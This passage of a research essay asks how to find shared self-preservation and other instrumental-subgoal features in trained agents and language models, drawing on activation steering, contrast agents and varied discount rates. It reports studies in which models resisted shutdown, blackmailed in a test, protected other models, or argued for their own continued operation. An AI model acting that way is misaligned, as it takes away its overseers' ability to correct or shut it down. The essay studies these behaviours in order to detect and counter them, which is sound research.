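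The agreement figures don't independently confirm that the rate rose and fell, because Gemini may have scored nearly every answer 0. A judge that never found an instrumental response would agree with GPT-4o on exactly the answers that GPT-4o had not counted as instrumental. Its agreement rate would be 75.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 53.9% at step 200, 88.2% at the end and 68.3% on average, almost exactly the reported figures. The average difference between the two judges' scores is also identical to GPT-4o's own average score after supervised fine-tuning (0.303) and at the end (0.224), as we would expect if Gemini had scored nearly every answer 0.

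Alparslan and colleagues list other limits. They studied one model family, 76 tasks give little statistical power, and no one checked a sample of the judgments by hand. An instrumental response also doesn't show that the model has a corresponding internal goal. The test also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). This model reasons before it answers, so if its reasoning grew longer during reinforcement learning, more answers may have been cut off before the model proposed a plan.

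If the rates are roughly right, they are evidence against a simple link between training on reward and convergent subgoals. If there were such a link, instrumental responses should increase as reward training continues, but the final model gave fewer than the model did before reward training began. Much of the early rise also came before reinforcement learning, since 10 of the 16 instrumental responses gained between supervised fine-tuning and the peak were already there after preference training.

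The result doesn't contradict the theorems about ideal agents, which lose future reward if they enter a dead end. A model that receives one maths problem and is rewarded for one answer gains nothing by surviving afterwards. Training on long tasks that someone could interrupt would test the argument better, since the model would lose reward if it were shut down.

The drop in instrumental responses doesn't show that any feature disappeared. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that later training may have made such responses less likely while leaving the underlying representations in place. If so, a comparison of activations could still find a feature for self-preservation in the final model.

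### Three sources of common behaviour

Models could behave alike because they imitate similar human text, because their developers give them similar safety training, or because they reason that staying in operation helps them achieve their goals. The argument for convergent subgoals predicts only the last of these. But any of the three could leave similar features in several models, and a comparison would then discard those features because they are shared.

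There is good evidence that training text alone can affect this kind of behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text containing different amounts of discussion about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

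Language models can learn self-preservation by imitation. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on example answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In new conversations about shutdown and replacement, the model then produced arguments for keeping it running. This training used no reinforcement learning, so the behaviour did not have to increase any reward to be learned.

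Imitation may also explain why models protect each other. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and the researchers suggest the models may be reproducing a human tendency to protect others. Keeping another model running could sometimes help a model with its task, but it is generally less useful than keeping itself running.

Safety training tends to make models alike by making them accept shutdown. According to Chin, Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate in its own test from 65% to 19% by training Claude on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. More recent Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. If several developers train their models this way, the models may all represent deferring to people similarly. An investigator who removed that feature because the models share it could underestimate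 how willing the models are to be shut down.

If instrumental reasoning is responsible, resistance should depend on whether survival helps the model achieve its goal. The DeepMind tests fit this, since the models didn't resist shutdown once they had finished the maths problems. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B chose the harmful option 46.4% of the time, up from 8.2%, when a prompt stressed that it must fulfil its mission and couldn't help anyone after a shutdown. But the prompt also said it would become "an inactive, useless entity", which may have encouraged it to act out a fear of death.

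These sources can also combine. A model may have learned from stories that an AI threatened with shutdown fights back, and it may use that knowledge when working out how to finish a task.

### Shutdown in the activations

Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that models represent self-preservation internally. In three open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B), they found a direction in the activations associated with a self-preserving character. Activations lay further along this direction when a model chose the harmful option. Adding the direction made harmful choices more common, and subtracting it made them rarer, though very large changes could damage the model's general performance.

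This makes it plausible that models from different developers have corresponding features. But Lu and colleagues tested each direction only in its own model, and two of the three models derive from Llama. The direction may also represent a type of character the model can portray, like the reckless speaker in Nadaf's experiments, rather than a subgoal the model pursues.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests activation steering on behaviours that include "survival instinct". In one test, steering moved the average probability of the measured answers from 0.44 to as low as 0.12 or as high as 0.67. This is further evidence that a model's answers about survival depend on features that researchers can manipulate, though the test measured answers to questions, not actions.

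Steering was much less effective in a very small model. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) looked for a direction in the model's activations that affects whether it chooses to keep a process running or let it stop. A classifier using the activations detected 75% of new shutdown scenarios. Changing the activations along the direction reversed the model's choice in only 2 of the 84 cases where the classifier had detected a shutdown and the model preferred to keep the process running. Both concerned the model's own shutdown, and none of the 51 cases about another process changed. The procedure allowed only limited changes to the activations, so larger ones might have had more effect. In this model, it was much easier to detect whether a prompt involved shutdown than to find a feature that controls the response.

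## Comparison designs that could reveal common subgoals

An investigator who trains the agents can choose how they differ, unlike someone comparing finished language models. To reveal a common subgoal, the comparison needs a control that lacks it. This could be an agent with an unusual reward, a different discount rate, or a different environment, or it could be a network with no reward. The investigator can also edit the shared features and observe how the agents behave.

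### An agent that wants the dead end

A comparison could add a fourth agent to the three that all head for the hub. This agent gets a reward of 1 per step in the dead end and nothing elsewhere. At a discount rate of 0.9, the dead end is worth 10 to it, and the hub is worth 0 because no path leads from there to the dead end.

| | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3 | Agent 4 | Average of all four | Deviation of agent 1 |
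|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6.75 | +2.25 |
| Dead end | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Hub minus dead end | 9 | 9 | −10 | 4.25 | +4.75 |

Agent 1 prefers the hub to the dead end by 9. Without agent 4 in the comparison, all 9 were in the shared component. With agent 4 included, 4.25 is shared and 4.75 is specific to agent 1, so the investigator can see that agent 1 would avoid the dead end.

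If we compare agent 1 with agent 4 alone, the average is 4.5 at the hub and 5 at the dead end. The shared part of the preference is then −0.5 and the specific part is 9.5. The specific part exceeds agent 1's original preference of 9 because the average is higher at the dead end, so subtracting it exaggerates that preference.

One unusual agent has little effect in a large group. With $n$ agents heading for the hub and one for the dead end, the specific part for each hub-seeking agent is $19/(n+1)$, which is 1.9 when $n = 9$ and 0.19 when $n = 99$. Comparing agents in pairs avoids this dilution. All these numbers follow from the formula for optimal values, and nobody has measured them in trained networks.

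The choice of subtraction still matters. If all four networks use the same direction for "hub rather than dead end", but with the opposite sign in agent 4, projecting out shared directions could delete the contrast between agent 4 and the others.

Making an agent prefer shutdown may also take a high reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) proves that shutdown can be optimal only if its reward exceeds that of every state in a certain set that the agent could otherwise reach and keep revisiting. In the hub environment, an agent that could instead receive 1 per step in an end state will choose the dead end only if it gives a reward of more than 0.9 per step.

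Another problem is that an agent that wants shutdown will shut itself down straight away instead of doing anything useful, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out. Agent 4 would therefore hardly ever see the hub once it had learned where the dead end is. Its network might have no feature for the hub, and the investigator could mistake agent 1's knowledge of the hub for part of agent 1's goal. Starting some of agent 4's episodes in the hub should help.

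A better contrast might be an agent that does useful work but doesn't care how long it runs. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained such agents with a reward that penalises them for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. Thorstad explains that a fully neutral agent chooses each available length with equal probability, and that the trained agents came close to this in grid worlds while doing their tasks nearly optimally. If a neutral agent valued the hub and the dead end equally, agent 1's preference of 9 would split into 4.5 shared and 4.5 specific.

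*Towards shutdownable agents*, a summary by the researchers, reports that the neutral agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers also trained language models this way and let them give something up to influence when they would be shut down. The average probability that they would do so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. These results concern behaviour. Comparing the activations of the neutral and conventional agents would test this design directly, but nobody appears to have done so.

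With any contrast agent, the investigator has to think of the subgoal in advance. Comparing the other agents with one that is indifferent to shutdown can reveal that they avoid shutdown. But if the indifferent agent needs resources as much as they do, the comparison would not reveal that acquiring resources is also a common subgoal.

### The same reward at different discount rates

Changing the discount rate can remove many subgoals at once. Turner and colleagues note that at a discount rate of 0, an optimal agent picks the next state with the highest reward. It has no reason to prepare for later states, so it has no instrumental subgoals.

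At a discount rate of $\gamma$, agent 1 values its own end state at $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the hub at $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying these values by $1-\gamma$ puts agents with different rates on one scale, where the end state is worth 1 and the hub is worth $\gamma$. If we compare a version of agent 1 trained at $\gamma = 0.9$ with one trained at $\gamma = 0$, the end state is worth 1 to both, but the hub is worth 0.9 to the first and 0 to the second. The terminal goal is therefore in the shared component and the subgoal in the specific one, which is the reverse of the usual comparison.

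Richens and colleagues proved that a fully short-sighted agent's policy need not contain a world model, so much of the map would also end up in the specific component. The difference between the two agents would then again mix subgoals with knowledge of the world.

A smaller change in the discount rate should work better. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 per step immediately, or spend two steps gathering tools and then get 3 per step. Starting immediately is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and gathering first is worth $3\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, so gathering first is better when $\gamma$ is above about 0.58. An agent trained at 0.55 should skip the tools and one trained at 0.61 should gather them, although both need nearly the same map. A third agent trained at 0.67 would be a useful control because it should also gather tools, so any difference between it and the agent at 0.61 probably comes from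 the discount rate itself. This calculation assumes ideal agents, and trained ones may not switch exactly at this threshold.

Comparing agents at two discount rates isn't always enough. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two branches in which the agent goes right for a delayed jackpot when the discount rate is above 0.5, and left otherwise. In its other example, the agent goes left at very low and very high rates and right in between. Comparing only the extremes there would miss whatever makes the right branch useful at intermediate rates.

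Theory also supports varying the discount rate when the investigator can observe only behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) examines how much of an agent's reward we can infer from its policy, for agents that get some credit for keeping their choices random. It proves that any set of state values fits a single agent's policy if we choose the reward to match. Agent 1's move to the hub could therefore mean that it likes the hub itself or that it wants something beyond it. But if we observe agents with the same reward at two different discount rates, we can often work out the reward, up to an added constant.

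Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition for this. If $T_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$, and there are $k$ actions and $|S|$ states, the condition is

$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} T_{a_1}-T_{a_2}\\ \vdots\\ T_{a_1}-T_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = |S|-1$$

In an environment without chance events, we can check this by drawing a line between two states whenever the agent can choose between them as its next state. The condition holds if the lines connect all the states. The hub environment fails because the lines connect the dead end to the hub and the end states to each other, but don't join these two groups or connect either to the start. The rank is 3, but it would have to be 5. Adding a state where the agent can stay or step directly to any other state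 would fix this.

*Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) contains the experiment closest to this design. It trained four separate value networks on the same transitions and reward, with discount rates of 0.75, about 0.92, about 0.97 and 0.99. The aim was to improve performance, which it did in 40 of 57 Atari games, and not to look for subgoals. Each network also received the activations of the network with the next lower rate, so an investigator interested in differences between the networks would have to leave out that connection.

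The networks need to be separate. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trained one agent to estimate values at several discount factors at once, which often improved its performance. But Che and colleagues show in a simplified model that when several estimates share features, the most far-sighted one, with the highest discount factor, influences those features most. The short-sighted estimates would therefore not be a good example of a network without subgoals.

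Far-sighted networks may also represent their environment less accurately. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) gives a simulated example in which the average representation error grew with the discount rate, though the paper doesn't claim that this always happens. Some of the difference between two agents could therefore come from representation error rather than preparation.

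### The same reward in a changed environment

The investigator can also keep the reward and discount rate but change the environment so that the subgoal no longer helps. For example, suppose we add exits from the dead end to all three end states. The dead end is now worth 9 to agent 1, the same as the hub, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. An agent trained here has the same terminal goal as the original agent 1 but lacks the subgoal. Subtracting the two agents' average would leave half of the original preference, 4.5, in the specific component.

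The two agents also need different maps, since one has to know about the exits. As a control, we can instead open a passage between end states 2 and 3, which changes the map but not agent 1's values. Features that respond to the new exits but not to this passage are better candidates for the subgoal.

A quicker version puts an already trained agent into the changed environment. Researchers have tested behaviour this way by giving an agent more keys than chests or removing the door that a key opens. If the agent still pursues the subgoal, it may have come to value the subgoal for its own sake, or it may not have noticed the change.

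*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much an investigator can learn by choosing the environments. In its example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. This behaviour is consistent with wanting only x, but also with liking another square, y, a little and passing through it when this doesn't make the route longer. Moving the walls reveals that y is rewarding too, and in a further maze the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

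Amin and Singh give a procedure for finding the reward of every state when the investigator can create any environment. The investigator first offers the agent choices between pairs of states. One environment can hold many pairs, so each experiment halves the candidates for the best state. The worst state can be found in the same way. For each remaining state, the investigator then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and uses binary search to find the odds at which the agent's choice changes. These searches can run for all the states at the same time. For 100 states and an error of at most 1% of the reward range, about 21 environments should be enough.

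Offering an agent a choice between staying in the hub forever and staying in the dead end forever would show whether it values the hub for its own sake. An agent that did would choose the hub, while agent 1 would have no preference.

Investigators usually can't change everything about an environment, so Amin and Singh also tested a case where they could only place walls in a 10×10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards was above 5, even for the best of many attempts. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, the error was 0.27. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random had an error of 0.97.

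The result depends on the agent acting optimally in every maze and having the same reward in all of them, but a trained network may fail in an unfamiliar maze. Rolland and colleagues also prove that, however many environments we use, we can't fully identify the reward if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes independently of everything the agent does. The agent can't choose between sun and rain, so its behaviour can't show how much it values either.

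Observing an agent in several environments helps to identify its reward, but doesn't show where its network stores subgoals. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to try to predict behaviour in new ones. An investigator who has identified the reward this way could calculate the instrumental subgoals by planning, and would then know what to look for in the shared component. Nobody appears to have compared the activations of agents trained in environments that differ only in whether achieving a subgoal leads to more reward.

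### A network that only predicts

A network trained to predict observations must represent how the environment works, but it has no goal. It can therefore serve as a reference model for distinguishing representations that agents share because they have common subgoals from those they share because they learned about the same environment.

| Where the feature appears | What it probably represents |
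|---|---|
| In the predictor and all the agents | Knowledge of the environment |
| In all the agents but not the predictor | A common subgoal |
| In only one agent | That agent's terminal goal, or a subgoal only it needs |

In practice the sorting would make mistakes in both directions. A predictor trained on recordings of the agents also has to predict what they do. The first three agents always go from the start to the hub, so the predictor would learn to predict this and could develop a feature for heading to the hub. The investigator would then misclassify the subgoal as knowledge. To avoid this, the investigator should give the predictor the agent's action as input and include plenty of random actions in the recordings. This isn't possible for a language model that learns to predict ordinary text, because the text is the behaviour of people with goals.

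The agents will also represent some information that the predictor doesn't need. For example, predicting the next image in a maze requires only the positions of nearby walls, but choosing a route requires the distance to the exit. That distance could appear in all the agents and not in the predictor, so the investigator would list it as a possible subgoal. Training the predictor to predict images many steps ahead should shorten the list.

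Networks with the same knowledge may organise it differently if they learn it for different purposes, as the two maze networks of Halvagal and colleagues did. Their differences appeared before performance peaked, so comparing networks early in training wouldn't avoid the problem. An agent and a pure predictor could differ even more.

Some of what this test needs already exists. The curious game agents described earlier each had a model that predicted the result of every action. But each agent was rewarded for its model's errors, so the investigator would also need agents with ordinary rewards. No published study seems to have used a predictor to identify common subgoals among agents trained on different rewards.

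### Editing the shared features

All these comparisons produce candidate subgoals. To test whether a candidate is a subgoal, the investigator can remove or amplify it in each agent and see what changes.

Suppose the first three agents share a feature that makes them go to the hub. If the investigator removes it, all three should enter the dead end more often. They should still predict correctly where each passage leads, and when started in the hub, each should still go to its own end state. Removing the knowledge that the hub leads to the end states would also send the agents into the dead end more often, but it would make their predictions worse, so the investigator needs to test the predictions to tell the two cases apart. For a network that only outputs actions, the investigator could train a small extra network to predict the next observation from the agent's activations, then use it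 unchanged after the removal.

A real subgoal can fail this test if the network stores it in several places or recomputes it from its map and terminal goal. Amplifying a feature may have an effect even when removing it doesn't, as with the corner vector in the cheese-seeking maze agent, so it is worth trying both. A large model may have nearly a million shared features, too many to test them all, so a contrast agent or a predictor would help make a shortlist.

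Davaripour tried something similar on one small language model and included scenarios unrelated to shutdown. Davaripour set the steering direction by calculating which change in the activations would most increase the model's preference for continuing over stopping, and accepted an edit only if the two valid answers together kept nearly all of their original probability. This is a good precaution because a large edit can make a model produce nonsense, which could look like a change of preference.

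None of the model's decisions changed in the unrelated scenarios, but this is limited evidence that the steering affects only self-preservation, because the procedure steered the model only when a classifier detected a shutdown. The classifier wrongly detected a shutdown in 8 of the 96 unrelated scenarios in the final test, so the model was never steered in the other 88. Testing whether a feature is specific to self-preservation would require editing it in the unrelated scenarios as well.

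The experiment also used only one model. The full design needs several agents with different rewards, one feature they share, and the same edit in all of them.

### Differences that don't come from goals

Agents with different rewards go to different places, so they learn from different data. An agent rewarded for collecting apples may see many apples and few caves, while one rewarded for exploring caves may see the opposite. If only one of them has a detailed feature for caves, that could reflect what the agent was rewarded for or just what it has seen. Recording both agents' activations on the same inputs doesn't solve this, because the features formed during training.

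The obvious remedy, training all the networks on the same data, causes other problems. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of networks to play Atari games. Both networks in a pair had the same design and reward, and learned from the same data in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights and in that one of them, the active network, chose the actions that produced the data. The passive network generally played much worse. On average across 57 games, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of the situations the active network encountered.

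Starting the two networks as identical copies didn't help. Ostrovski and colleagues froze one copy of a trained network to generate data and continued training the other on that data. In all but the easiest games, the second copy quickly got worse. They attribute this mainly to networks misjudging actions that are rare in the data. Passive networks, which learn from another network's data, did relatively better when the active network took more random actions, so an investigator who wants to use shared data should include many random actions in it.

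The order of training can also matter when the agents are retrained copies of one original. Brown and Young found that if two successive goal objects shared a feature, such as shape, the agent came to value that feature more and the second object's other features less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Two copies retrained on different rewards may therefore differ because one of the new goals happened to resemble the old one.

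The investigator should at least use the same learning algorithm for every agent, which is possible in all these designs except the comparison with a predictor. Training several agents on each reward, with different random starting weights, also helps. If agents with the same reward differ as much as agents with different rewards do, the investigator has no grounds for attributing the differences to their goals. The same check applies to a contrast agent such as agent 4. Its representation of the hub should differ from agent 1's by more than the representations in two separately trained copies of agent 1 differ from each other.
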